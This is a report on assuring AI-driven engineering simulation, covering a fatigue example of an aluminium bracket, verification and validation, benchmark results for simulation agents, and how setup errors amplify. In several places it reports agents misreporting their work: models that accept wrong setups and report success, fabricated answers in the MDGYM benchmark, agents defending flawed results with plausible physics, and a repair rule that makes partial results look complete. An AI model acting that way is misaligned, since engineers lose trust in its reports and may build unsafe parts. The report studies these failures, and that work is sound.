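# Assuring AI-driven engineering simulation for industrial design decisions

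## How engineering simulation works and what AI now does in it

Engineering simulation is the use of computer models to predict how a product will behave before anyone builds it. Engineers run simulations to learn whether a beam will bend too far, a chip will overheat or a car body will produce too much drag, and they base many design decisions on the results. Language models with software tools now write the input for these simulations, run them, read the results and sometimes choose the design. Other machine-learning models predict the result without running the simulation. Assuring such a result means showing with evidence that it is good enough for the decision based on it.

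### One simulation, from question to decision

In this example, an aluminium bracket holds a 2 kg electronics box on the side of a machine. The machine turns 25 times a second and shakes the bracket with a peak acceleration of three times gravity (3 g). The designer needs to know whether the bracket will fail within the machine's life from fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated load. The figures are illustrative and simple enough to check by hand.

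The engineer starts with the geometry, a plate 40 mm wide and 5 mm thick that carries the box 80 mm out from its mounting flange, with a fillet (a rounded inner corner) where plate and flange meet. The engineer leaves out bolt threads and paint, judging that they don't matter here. A mesh then divides the solid into thousands of small blocks called elements, which are smallest at the fillet because the stress changes fastest there. The engineer specifies the material's stiffness (69 GPa for aluminium) and density, represents the box as a 2 kg mass, applies the shaking at 25 Hz and holds the flange rigid, which assumes that the bolts don't give. Because the load vibrates, the engineer chooses a vibration analysis rather than a static one. Together, these choices form the setup, which is everything the solver receives before it runs, including the physical models and the numerical settings.

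The solver computes how far every point of the bracket moves. Post-processing turns those movements into stresses and coloured plots. The engineer uses these to read the quantity of interest, the number on which the decision depends, which here is the amplitude of the stress at the fillet. A hand calculation gives nearly the same value. The bracket and box would vibrate at about 46 Hz if struck, which is their natural frequency. Shaking them at 25 Hz amplifies the force by a factor of 1.4, to 83 N. That force causes a bending stress of 40 MPa at the root of the plate, and the fillet raises it by half, to 60 MPa.

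In the last step, the engineer compares the bracket's calculated stress with an allowable value, which is the alloy's fatigue strength divided by a factor of safety. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines this factor as a multiplier that ensures the real system is adequate for its requirements. If the allowable value is 70 MPa, the bracket passes by a small margin.

This example uses finite element analysis. Within each element, the solver approximates the displacement by using simple functions to interpolate between its values at a few points, called nodes. Summing the stiffness of all elements turns the equations of elasticity into one large set of algebraic equations, **K** **U** = **F**, where **K** is the stiffness, **U** the unknown displacements of the nodes and **F** the forces. For vibration at angular frequency ω, the equations also include the part's mass **M**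 and become (**K** − ω²**M**) **U** = **F** if damping is small enough to ignore.

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) does the same for gases and liquids. Many CFD codes use the finite volume method, which divides the space around or inside the product into cells and balances the mass, momentum and energy that cross the faces of each cell. The Ansys solver manual page *Definition of Errors in CFD Simulations* explains that resolving every eddy of a turbulent flow would take too much computing. Engineers therefore add a turbulence model, an empirical approximation of the eddies. They choose this model during setup, and their choice can change the result.

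### What AI hands to the next engineer

AI now prepares and runs a conventional solver, replaces the solver, or runs the whole design loop in this chain. Whoever receives the result has different things to check in each case.

A simulation agent is a language model that uses tools to write setups, run solvers, repair failures and report results. The solver remains conventional. *VFEAgent* (2026) describes how the field moved from helpers for single steps, such as meshing, to agents that carry out the whole sequence of geometry, mesh, simulation and analysis. Systems differ in how much code the language model may write. In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026), the model interprets the request and can write code for unusual shapes, but fixed templates supply the solver code. In MCP-SIM, which also uses FEniCS, agents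 write the solver code from scratch.

For the bracket, such an agent hands over an input file, a solver log, plots and a report that gives 60 MPa. An engineer can inspect more of this handover than of the other two. The system in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) writes input files for three structural-analysis programs, and an engineer can open the generated model in the program's own interface to see the geometry, loads, supports and materials. The bracket's input file shows that the flange is rigid, but it may not show why or whether anyone asked for that.

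In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) automated nearly all of this job, starting from only a photograph of a steel L-bracket held against a wall. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the dimensions, the steel grade and a likely shelf load, built a mesh of 171,504 nodes and ran seven finite element analyses. They found that the bracket fails and tried a version twice as thick. This took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar, compared with two to four days by hand. Wilke then measured the real bracket. Five dimensions were outside the agents' ±15% bands, including the steel's thickness (3.0 mm, not 2.5) and the arm's length (150 mm, not 125). By luck, these two errors partly offset each other. With the measured values, the agents' bending formula gives a stress of 400 MPa instead of 480, so the bracket still fails against the allowable 133 MPa. Wilke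 concludes that a professional engineer has to review and sign any such analysis.

A surrogate is a model trained on earlier simulation or test data to predict results without running the solver. Luminary trained one on 5,000 crash simulations of a single car, the 2010 Toyota Yaris. According to Internet Info Agency's *Luminary Unveils SHIFT-Crash* (2026), a report of the vendor's launch, it predicts deformation and stress in seconds, where a conventional run takes hours. A bracket surrogate would take the thickness and fillet radius and return 60 MPa almost at once. The next engineer would then have a number and perhaps a stress plot, but no solver run for this bracket to inspect. The prediction depends on the training data, so if every bracket in that data had a rigid flange, the prediction assumes one too, and the output may not show it.

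An agent can also run the whole design loop, changing the part, simulating it, reading the results and changing it again. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. The agent could set about 1,650 values of the stent's geometry and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. It reduced a high percentile of the strain in the bends of the struts by 32%, using $19 of model calls. With the same number of simulations, the industrial shape optimiser Tosca started from the original design, reduced this strain measure by a tenth and then stalled. A person wrote the simulation setup, because weaker language models accept wrong setups and report success.

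A design loop produces a new shape and a record of trials, and the engineer has to check the objective and the limits as well as the final run. Starostina and colleagues set every limit as an absolute value because a longer stent shortens less in percentage terms without being any better. They also tested an earlier design, which was 25% better in the fast model that the agent used, in a slower and more complete model. In the slower model, the strain was 14% lower, still a real gain, but the stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, a step that the fast model leaves out.

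Suppose the simulation of the bracket treats the 3 g vibration as a steady load, and the agent has to save weight. A 4 mm plate would be a fifth lighter and would pass, with a calculated stress of 66 MPa. But the thinner plate also has a lower natural frequency, 33 Hz, closer to the machine's 25 Hz. Under the real vibration, the stress would be about 155 MPa, more than twice the allowable value.

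### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Three activities give a simulation result its credibility. Verification checks that the equations are solved correctly and accurately enough. Validation compares results with measurements to check that the equations and inputs represent reality well enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the result could be from the truth and what could cause the error. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation*, a guide that NASA hosts, describes verification as examining the mathematics by comparison with exact results and validation as examining the science by comparison with experiments.

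Definitions vary between organisations. NASA's standard defines verification more broadly, as a model's compliance with its requirements and specifications. The engineering society ASME has its own terminology standard, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), with a new edition due in 2027. The narrower meaning of verification is more useful for judging a single result, because it separates whether the solver did the sums correctly from whether it was given the right sums.

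Verification of the bracket simulation has two parts. Running the solver on a plain beam with a known exact solution tests the software, and one set of such tests covers many later uses. Refining the mesh at the fillet to see whether the calculated stress of 60 MPa changes tests this particular run, and the engineer has to repeat it for every run that differs much from earlier ones. Validation would mean bolting a real bracket to a shaker table with a strain gauge near the fillet. For uncertainty quantification, the engineer varies the inputs that aren't known exactly. If the bolted joint flexes slightly and the natural frequency drops from 46 to 36 Hz, the stress rises to 82 MPa and the bracket fails. An accurate report would therefore give a range of stresses that extends from below the limit to above it.

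NASA calls uncertainty about the stiffness of that joint epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and measurement can reduce it. Variation from one bracket to the next is aleatory, meaning that it remains unless someone changes the system or how it operates. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* separates both from error, which is a recognisable deficiency that does not come from lack of knowledge. Errors enter a simulation from five sources.

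| Source | Example on the bracket | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A bug in the solver, or in a script that an agent wrote to extract the stress | A case with a known exact answer |
| Discretisation | Elements too coarse at the fillet, so the peak stress reads low | A finer mesh |
| Physical model | A steady load in place of a vibrating one | Measurement, or an engineer who knows the machine |
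| Inputs | The stiffness of steel in place of aluminium | Comparison with the drawing, the material data and the request |
| Interpretation | A fatigue stress compared with the yield strength | A second reader of the report |

Verification checks the software and the discretisation, but not the inputs. This gap matters because agents now write the inputs. A setup error occurs when the setup does not match the engineering question or misrepresents the physics, and even a fully converged solution can contain one.

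Discretisation can also affect how a result should be interpreted. Refining the mesh of Wilke's L-bracket changed the deflection by 2.7% but raised the peak stress from 1,166 to 1,651 MPa. The peak was at the edge of a rigid support, where the idealised stress is infinite, so the computed value keeps rising as the mesh is refined. The agents recognised this and based the design check on the bending stress at the corner. An agent that reported the maximum stress would have given a figure with no physical meaning.

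How much error is tolerable depends on how the result is used. According to the NPARC overview, absolute values need more accuracy than differences between designs, which in turn need more than qualitative information. If two runs carry errors E₁ and E₂, the computed difference between the designs is off only by E₂ − E₁, so an error common to both cancels. A mediocre model can therefore be good enough to compare two fillet radii on the same bracket, but not to check a computed stress of 60 MPa against an allowable 70 MPa. The cancellation fails when a design change alters the error, as thinning the plate did under the wrong load.

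### Why a finished run proves little

The solver's run on the bracket finds displacements that satisfy the equations in the input file, but no step compares the file with the real bracket. If someone enters the stiffness of steel by mistake, the run still finishes normally. It gives a natural frequency of 79 Hz and a stress of 47 MPa, which make the bracket look safer than it is. This is a silent error, meaning that the simulation completes and gives a plausible but wrong result. In Wilke's study, three different assumptions about how the screws hold the bracket gave peak stresses of 799, 1,651 and 2,024 MPa, and every run finished.

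Flow solvers approach the answer by repeated correction, and the NPARC glossary distinguishes two kinds of convergence. Iterative convergence means that the numbers have stopped changing on the given mesh. Grid convergence means that they approach the true solution of the equations as the mesh gets finer. A log file can show iterative convergence, but showing grid convergence takes several runs on different meshes. The glossary adds that robustness, the ability of a numerical method to deliver a solution from poor starting values and settings, generally comes with lower accuracy. An AI agent that repairs its own failed runs and stops at the first one that completes can therefore accept a more forgiving but less accurate setting as readily as a correct one.

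### Industrial use in 2026

Manufacturers' statements mostly describe surrogates and assistants used before or alongside conventional simulation. GM wrote in June 2026 that its AI-powered virtual wind tunnel lets designers and aerodynamicists see in real time how a surface change affects drag. The race-car maker Dallara is working with IBM on a surrogate for exploring aerodynamic shapes before it runs full-vehicle simulations (IBM, 2026). According to IBM Research, Dallara estimates that evaluating a typical set of several hundred shapes would take minutes instead of days, though the results so far are preliminary. These uses mostly involve comparing designs, where a surrogate's errors may cancel.

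BMW applies AI to the last step, reading the results. With the French company Mistral AI, it is training a model on its crash-simulation data to point out where a structure absorbs energy and which anomalies deserve a closer look. BMW Group's *AI in crash simulations* calls the model a copilot, not a replacement for engineers. BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has accumulated more than a petabyte of crash data, according to *Your next BMW will be safer*, from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation.

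The public evidence on agents that run the solver comes mainly from companies that sell them. In July 2026, the software vendor Synopsys announced its first fully autonomous simulation workflow, for electronics cooling (*Synopsys Showcases Comprehensive Autonomous Engineering Workflows from Silicon to Systems*, carried by Design & Reuse). Another vendor, Rescale, describes agents running multi-step aerodynamic simulations with McLaren (*NAFEMS Americas 2026*, 2026). Both were demonstrations, which are weak evidence of routine use.

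The adoption figures also come from vendor surveys. For *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026), SimScale, which sells cloud simulation software, polled 350 senior engineering leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees in the US, the UK and Germany. Of these, 80% were running pilots and 9% had a mature programme. Surrogates were in use at 92%, but extensively at only 8%. Autonomous agents were used in 19% of simulation workflows, including experiments. The respondents were executives, not the analysts who do the work, so the figures may overstate adoption. *SimScale Polled Engineers on AI, and One in Twenty Are Scaling It* (2026) reports that in a later SimScale audience poll, only one respondent in twenty was moving AI from pilot into standard workflows.

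At 87% of the companies in the survey, an AI may make a pass/fail decision on a design only under a defined oversight framework.

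## Know how AI-generated setups go wrong

Anyone who oversees a simulation agent needs to know which of its errors the solver will catch. The solver catches few, because it stops only when it cannot read the input or find a solution. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), which concerns agents that simulate materials atom by atom, distinguishes silent errors from loud and benign ones. A loud error crashes the run or gives an absurd result, as when an agent sets the temperature to 3,000 K instead of 300 K. A benign error departs from the request but hardly affects the physics, as when the time step is half as long as requested.

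### Six kinds of error

Whether a mistake stops the run depends largely on where it enters the work. The middle column of the table shows what each kind of error could look like on the aluminium bracket.

| Error | On the bracket | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | A misspelt material command | Stops |
| Valid parts that do not fit together | The box's mass in kilograms, in a model whose other units imply tonnes | Stops or stays silent, depending on the clash |
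| A setup that differs from the request | The stiffness of steel in place of aluminium | Silent |
| An over-simplified model | A steady load in place of the vibration | Silent |
| A tutorial setting copied where it does not apply | An element size from an example that has no fillet | Usually silent |
| A wrong extraction of the result | The stress in the middle of the plate, reported as the stress at the fillet | Silent |

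Invalid input is the least dangerous fault, because it produces no result that could mislead a designer, and the error message often points to the faulty file. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, tested agents on OpenFOAM, an open-source flow solver that reads its setup from a folder of text files. One run failed at launch because the agent had specified a type of gas mixture that this version of OpenFOAM does not support. The log listed the supported type, and switching to it fixed that failure. *VFEAgent* breaks down the failures of general language models that write scripts for the finite element program Abaqus. In 45% of the failures, the script typically defined the whole model but never submitted the job. Another 30% involved calls to functions that do not exist, and 25% involved unsafe commands such as deleting a protected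 part of the model database.

Parts of a setup that are valid on their own can conflict. For example, if every surface of a component has a prescribed heat flow, the conditions fix only temperature differences and not the temperature itself, so a steady calculation has no unique answer. *PDE-Agents* (2026) lists such combinations among the main causes of its failed runs. Other conflicts cause no visible failure. In a factory model in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), agents stopped two machines for the operator's break but did not stop the operator. The software therefore counted the break as work and put the operator's utilisation at 94% instead of 88%, although the throughput was correct.

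A setup can also be consistent but describe the wrong problem. When Xiao and colleagues asked an agent running the model MiniMax M2.1 to simulate flow around an obstacle, the mesh lacked the obstacle in two of four cases. An empty channel is a valid flow problem, so the missing obstacle does not stop the solver. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) gives another example, a valid material assigned to the wrong region.

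Over-simplification is harder to call an error, because every model simplifies. In *ChatCFD*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an agent reproduce published simulations, including the flow around an aerofoil. The aerofoil needs freestream conditions, which represent open air at the outer edge of the model. The language model often used a generic inlet and outlet instead, unless the system made it work through the source article in detail. With the full system, eight of ten attempts ran, but only four matched the article's setup.

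Many agents rely on copying from a tutorial, one of the worked examples that come with a solver, to get a run to finish. This goes wrong when the example is similar to the requested case but not the same. When Xiao and colleagues' agent was asked for a cylinder set off-centre in a channel, it found a tutorial with an off-centre cylinder and reused its mesh without changing the offset or the channel size.

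Wrong extraction has the thinnest evidence of these errors. The atomistic study mentions an analysis option that, when an agent misuses it, invalidates the result without warning. In *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark for molecular simulation, 1% to 7% of failed runs had incorrect post-processing and 1% to 6% had fabricated answers, depending on the model. A repair rule in *CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) shows how wrong extraction could arise in structural analysis. If the script requests missing results, the rule rewrites it to read the last available load step. Solvers often apply a load in steps, so if a run stopped at 80% of the load, the plot would show the stress at 80% and look complete.

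Stronger models may make a larger share of errors that are harder to see, because an agent that gets the syntax right gets far enough to make other mistakes. Among failed runs in *MDGYM*, 31% of those by GPT 5.5 and 18% of those by Claude Opus 4.8 contained an incorrect simulation, compared with 1% for the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, which mostly failed on syntax. These percentages cover only failed runs, one run can count in several categories, and the figures don't separate silent errors from obvious ones.

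Asking the agent whether its result is right is a poor way to find setup errors. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes simulations in which the transport equations did not conserve the transported material, so that a substance appeared to run out. Agents can defend such results with sophisticated and internally consistent physics, and further prompting produces more justification instead of corrected equations. A good written summary is also weak evidence that the simulation is correct. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the system's descriptions of the intended physics were accurate 97.4% of the time, but only 68% of its attempts produced a physically correct simulation.

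### Flow simulation scores since 2025

Early systems often failed visibly. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) includes a test called FoamBench, in which an agent has to write and run OpenFOAM cases from a short description. FoamBench has 110 basic cases, which are variations on 11 tutorials, and 16 advanced cases, which were written by experts and require new geometry or a choice of turbulence model. A case passes if it runs and its flow field is close enough to a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted once and without tools, passed 4.5% of the basic cases. Inside Foam-Agent, a specialised system that retrieves similar cases and reviews its own errors, the same model ran 84% of the basic cases to completion and passed 34%. It passed a quarter of the advanced cases.

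ChatCFD, a specialised system built on two DeepSeek models, also completes some simulations that are wrong. Fan and colleagues ran it on 315 OpenFOAM cases. It completed 82.1% of them, and 68.1% were also faithful to the physics the user described. Wrong boundary conditions, initial conditions and starting fields accounted for 60% of the errors in runs that finished. These mistakes rarely stop a solver from converging, so an agent that repairs its work from error messages doesn't find them.

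Newer models have closed part of this gap. Xiao and colleagues tested MiniMax M2.1 on nine of the advanced cases that are close to existing tutorials. With a general prompt, it finished four. When instructed to start from the nearest tutorial and change as little as possible, it finished all nine, and seven were close to the reference. GPT-5.2 built usable meshes for the four obstacle flows and ran all four simulations to the end. Xiao and colleagues judged the resulting flow patterns physically plausible, which is a weaker test than comparison with a reference solution.

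### General coding agents against specialised systems

A general coding agent is a language model in a software harness that lets it edit files, run commands and react to error messages. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) compared four such agents with systems built for computer-aided engineering (CAE). Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 passed 106 of the 110 basic FoamBench cases (96.4%). Foam-Agent 2.0, which divides the work among six specialised agents, has a published pass rate of 88.2% on these cases. The weakest of the four general agents, running Qwen3.5-Plus, passed 77%.

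Shi and Zhang then removed parts of the setup to see what produced the score. Without tutorials, the best agent passed 80.9% of the cases. It passed 92.7% when it could choose to open tutorials from a list, and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one first. Also telling it to reflect on the files before running the solver made no difference. Tutorials helped less on SimBench, a set of tasks for another solver, where the pass rate rose from 49% to 56%.

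Repair rounds also mattered. Shi and Zhang limited how many times the agent could call an OpenFOAM program. Most cases need at least two calls, one to build the mesh and one to solve. The pass rate was 71.8% with a limit of two calls, 77.3% with three, 90.0% with five and 96.4% with ten. Part of this gain comes from cases that need extra preparation steps, which also count as calls.

An agent that relies on tutorials can trust them too much. Shi and Zhang list this among their failure modes, describing an agent that adopts every setting from the tutorial and misses a condition that the request implies. Their own prompt encourages this by forbidding the agent to change the tutorial's mesh even if it "looks too coarse", since the fields would no longer line up with the reference solution and the case would fail. They also tell the agent to keep a special water depth around a bump even if the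 request specifies uniform initial conditions, and one of the 11 tutorials behind FoamBench is shallow water flowing over a square bump. These rules suit variations on known tutorials, but on a new part the mesh rule would prevent a refinement that the result may need, and the water rule could leave an unrequested feature in the model.

The same agents did much worse on FEABench, which has 15 problems for the commercial program COMSOL. An agent solves a problem if its answer is within 10% of the correct value. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved 5 of 15, the same as the specialised system. FEABench differs from FoamBench in solver, physics and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show why the scores fell, but it does show that scoring 96% on one set of simulation tasks doesn't mean an agent will do well on another.

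The scoring method alone can change a benchmark result substantially. In some configurations on FoamBench, Shi and Zhang found a difference of roughly 20 percentage points between an execution-based score judged by a language model and a strict comparison of the computed fields. Most other benchmarks in their study check only that the case runs, or use a language model as the judge.

Each of Shi and Zhang's figures comes from a single run per configuration. *MarkovSim* (2026), which tests an agent on six simulation problems, calls single-run results unreliable indicators of capability. The comparison with specialised systems is further weakened because it uses scores from earlier publications, in which those systems ran on older language models. The 88.2% may also count finished runs instead of correct ones, since Somasekharan and colleagues had found that an earlier version of Foam-Agent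 finished 84% of runs but got only 34% right. Shi and Zhang do show that a general agent with the right tutorial can handle cases of this type, but how a specialised system would score with the same language model is still unknown.

### Factory models with a known answer

The most careful count of silent errors comes from factory planning. Discrete-event simulation models a factory as a series of events, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing, to predict throughput and waiting times. The agent's job is much the same as in engineering simulation, turning a written request into a model, although the model solves no equations of stress or flow. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote 18 such tasks, built a reference model for each and fixed the pass criteria before the main runs. Throughput and utilisation had to be within 5% of the reference, and queue lengths and waiting times within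 15%. They tested the model the agent built and ignored the agent's report.

Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes. Of the other 15 attempts, 2 ran out of their token allowance, the amount of text that an agent may process, and 13 were silent errors, in which the model built and ran but was invalid. Across all 243 attempts, which included a second model and versions of the software with features removed, 207 models were valid, 6 attempts hit the token limit and 30 failed silently. No model failed the automatic test that it builds and runs. Outside factory simulation, Rawat's *Plausible but Wrong* found that silent incorrect computation was also the main failure of an agent given one attempt at astrophysics tasks.

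Comparing the models with the reference models exposed all 30 errors. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also tried to find the errors without a reference, using eight checks on how a model behaves. One check, that nobody is busy at a stopped station, caught all 15 cases in which the operator worked through the break. A sixteenth faulty model failed a check for a reason unrelated to its error. The checks raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira already knew the failures when they wrote the checks, so this is probably the best that such checks would do.

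The checks could not detect the other half of the errors, because those simulation models were consistent but answered a different question from the one asked. In nine, the request said that demand had doubled, and the agent doubled it in a starting model that already included the increase. Three used the wrong unit of time, two added a priority rule that nobody had requested, and one handled a forklift differently from the description. A fidelity check, which compares the setup with the request, could have found these errors. The request about doubled demand was partly at fault, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira class it as ambiguous. But the agent made the same choice in all nine attempts at that task, across two different AI models, and never asked a question.

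Two of the models with the wrong time unit were used to find the best distribution of buffer space along a production line. Both gave the correct distribution, but the throughput they calculated was 60 times too low. The mistake made the absolute value wrong without changing the ranking, as with two designs that share a discretisation error.

Defining the quantity of interest precisely seems to prevent some errors. On six of the tasks, the same agent also wrote Python using the SimPy library, and all 18 attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in the paper's own simulator, SimuLean. All three failures involved the operator's break. The instructions for the Python version defined utilisation as time spent working on a part, which nearly rules out that mistake.

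### An error in the published model

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then gave the agent an industrial case, a robotised workshop that welds steel joints for the foundations of offshore wind turbines. Each foundation, called a jacket, needs 12 of these joints, and the target was one jacket per week. The workshop has 13 operators, a welding robot, four overhead cranes and two rail carts. An expert team that included Pernas-Álvarez had already published a model of the workshop, built in the commercial program FlexSim. The request to the agent was about 2,400 words long, and its rules came from that model.

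The agent modelled the workshop nine times, six times in SimuLean and three times in Python. Every model ran, and every report was plausible. The published model gave 4.84 working days per jacket. The SimuLean models gave between 4.86 and 5.12, and the Python models between 5.11 and 5.14.

Three models that followed the text literally agreed closely with each other and all came out about 6% slower than the published model, which made the difference harder to dismiss as a slip in one model. Checking the published model stage by stage showed that one fitting operation occupied the crane in the wrong part of the building. With that corrected, the published model gave 4.98 days, with an uncertainty of 0.06, and nine new agent-built models based on a corrected request were all within 0.4% of it. The error mattered for the design because the published model's original result of 4.84 days seemed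 to meet the workshop's target of five working days with 3% to spare, while the corrected models met it in only about half of the simulated cases.

In some of the agent-built models that were closest to the published figure before the correction, the agent had openly approximated some of the rules. Judging the models by their agreement with a trusted number therefore favoured the less faithful ones. Whether a simplification is harmless can also depend on a setting elsewhere in the model. In three of the six SimuLean models, the agent had merged several assembly beds into a single station so that an optimiser could vary the number of beds. These models were about 3% slower under the faulty crane rule, but the difference disappeared under the corrected rule.

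Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira conclude that building a model twice is now affordable for decisions that matter, since a Python version of the workshop cost about $2 in model calls. This is reasonable if the second model can err independently of the first. Repeated builds expose random slips and differences in structure, but they did not expose the doubled demand because every attempt misread the same sentence in the same way. The study also covers only one workshop and one company's AI models, and it compares results with another simulation rather than with measurements from a working plant.

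### What a success rate says about an industrial case

An engineer who receives a finished result wants to know how often finished runs are wrong. Headline success rates don't give this number because they count both crashes and silent errors as failures. Three of the studies report enough data to calculate it.

| Study | Runs that finished | Runs that were correct | Finished runs that were wrong |
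|---|---|---|---|
| Somasekharan and colleagues, Foam-Agent on basic FoamBench cases | 84% | 34% | 60% |
| Fan and colleagues, ChatCFD | 82% | 68% | 17% |
| Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 86% | 12% |

The studies used different tasks and different definitions of correct, so the last column does not show a trend. Even in the most favourable of the three, about one finished model in eight was wrong. Some published rates don't measure correctness at all. Lin and colleagues report a completion rate of 92.7% for their best method on simple beams, plates and cylinders, but they count a run as complete if it produced at least one image. Human raters scored the quality of those images separately.

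An agent's score also depends on the test cases as much as on the agent. Foam-Agent completed 84% of the runs in tests by Somasekharan and colleagues but 42% in tests by Fan and colleagues. When there are few cases, chance has a large effect on the score. Solving 5 of 15 problems on FEABench is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

Even a pass may not be accurate enough for a design decision. Somasekharan and colleagues measure the error of a flow field with the normalised mean squared error,

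NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²,

where yᵢ is the reference value at point i and ŷᵢ is the agent's value. A case passes at 10% or less. Because the errors are squared, 10% corresponds to a typical error of √0.1, or 32% of the typical value in the field. The measure also averages over the whole domain. Suppose that the slow air behind an obstacle fills 5% of the domain and that a run misses it completely, showing full speed everywhere. The NMSE would be about 5%, a comfortable pass, although the drag would be badly wrong.

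FEABench and *MarkovSim* both use a tolerance of 10% on a single number, which is stricter but still wide for some decisions. *MarkovSim* justifies it by arguing that results from sound models fall well inside the tolerance and real mistakes fall far outside it. On the bracket, however, a calculated stress of 60 MPa would pass even if the correct value were 66 MPa, and that 6 MPa error is more than half of the calculated margin to the allowable 70 MPa.

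The largest difference between a benchmark and an industrial case is how much the request specifies. FoamBench prompts name the solver, the boundary conditions and the physical parameters, and the basic cases have a close tutorial to follow. A new product may have no close example, and its drawing and specification may leave out conditions that an experienced engineer would ask about. FoamBench's 110 basic cases are also about ten variations on each of 11 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 110 unrelated cases would.

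Benchmarks are useful for choosing between two tools if both run the same cases under the same scoring and neither alters the task to pass the test. A low score is a good reason to reject a tool for similar work, but an engineer can't use a high score to identify which finished run is wrong, and it reveals little about how the agent fills gaps in a request. Across the 243 attempts at factory models, the agents never asked for clarification. If the request for the bracket leaves out the stiffness of the bolted joint, an agent that behaves the same way will pick a value and continue without asking.

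## Trace what a setup error does to the design

Suppose an agent guesses the stiffness of the bracket's bolted joint and nobody notices. The safety margin may be large enough to cover the resulting error in the calculated stress. The error does more harm if the life of the part depends steeply on stress, if an optimiser picks a design because the error makes it look better than it is, if other projects copy the setup, or if the company has dropped the checks that would have exposed the mistake.

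### Amplification

Engineers often describe fatigue life with a power law, N = Cσ⁻ᵐ. N is the number of load cycles before the part fails, σ is the stress amplitude, and C and m come from tests on the material. Suppose that m is 5 and that the simulation understates the stress by 15%, so the calculated stress is 0.85 times the true one. The ratio of true to predicted life is then

N(true) / N(predicted) = (σ(true) / σ(calculated))⁻⁵ = 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

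The part lasts about 44% of its predicted life, so a bracket designed for ten years fails after about four and a half. With an exponent of 3, the part would last 61% of its predicted life, and with an exponent of 10, only 20%.

The step from setup to stress can also amplify an error. When the bracket's joint flexes, the natural frequency falls by about a fifth, but the stress rises by more than a third, from 60 to 82 MPa. With an exponent of 5, the bracket lasts only about a fifth of its predicted life.

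Errors in geometry can change the results even more. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built agents that size beams, trusses and frames, and they warn in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* that language models may confuse one span of a beam with its total length. Under a uniform load, the bending moment grows with the square of the span and the deflection with its fourth power. If the request describes a beam with two spans of 6 m and the agent takes 6 m as the total, each span becomes 3 m. The calculated moment is then a quarter of the true value and the deflection a sixteenth.

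Other quantities are less sensitive to setup errors. In a linear static analysis, a load that is 15% too low gives a deflection that is 15% too low. A pass/fail decision stays the same until the error exceeds the margin, and then it reverses.

The stent that GPT-6 Astra redesigned gives an idea of how steeply damage can rise with strain in a detailed material model. Starostina and colleagues ran the slower simulation on an earlier design by the agent, where the main measure of strain fell by 14%, and found 24% less strain in the most strained bend and 63% less damage at the most damaged spot. The designs being compared also differ in shape, so this doesn't cleanly measure how damage depends on strain, but it suggests that modestly understating strain could hide a lot of damage.

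### Selection and the optimiser's curse

An error that makes a design look better than it is raises the chance that the company builds it, while an error in the other direction may make the company miss a good idea. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased.

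Take 100 designs that are all equally good, and suppose that the simulation's error for each is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2%. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out how to calculate the winner's advantage. If Φ(z) is the probability that one error is below z standard deviations, the probability that all n errors are below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

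aₙ = ∫ z · n Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(z) dz,

where φ is the normal density. For n = 100 the integral is about 2.51, so the winner looks 2.51 × 2% ≈ 5% better than it is. It has no real advantage over the other 99.

| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | With errors of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |

The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best design's estimate, and the winner's true value is no higher than that design's true value. The winner's overstatement is therefore at least as large as the error in the best design's estimate, and that error averages zero. For a quantity the designer wants to minimise, such as stress, the signs reverse and the winner's estimated stress is too low.

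The winning design's estimate is overstated most when the candidates are equally good. If one design is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit and its estimate needs little correction. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the original paper, which gave 0.22 for a spacing of one because of an error in its simulation model that a reader at a consulting firm noticed.

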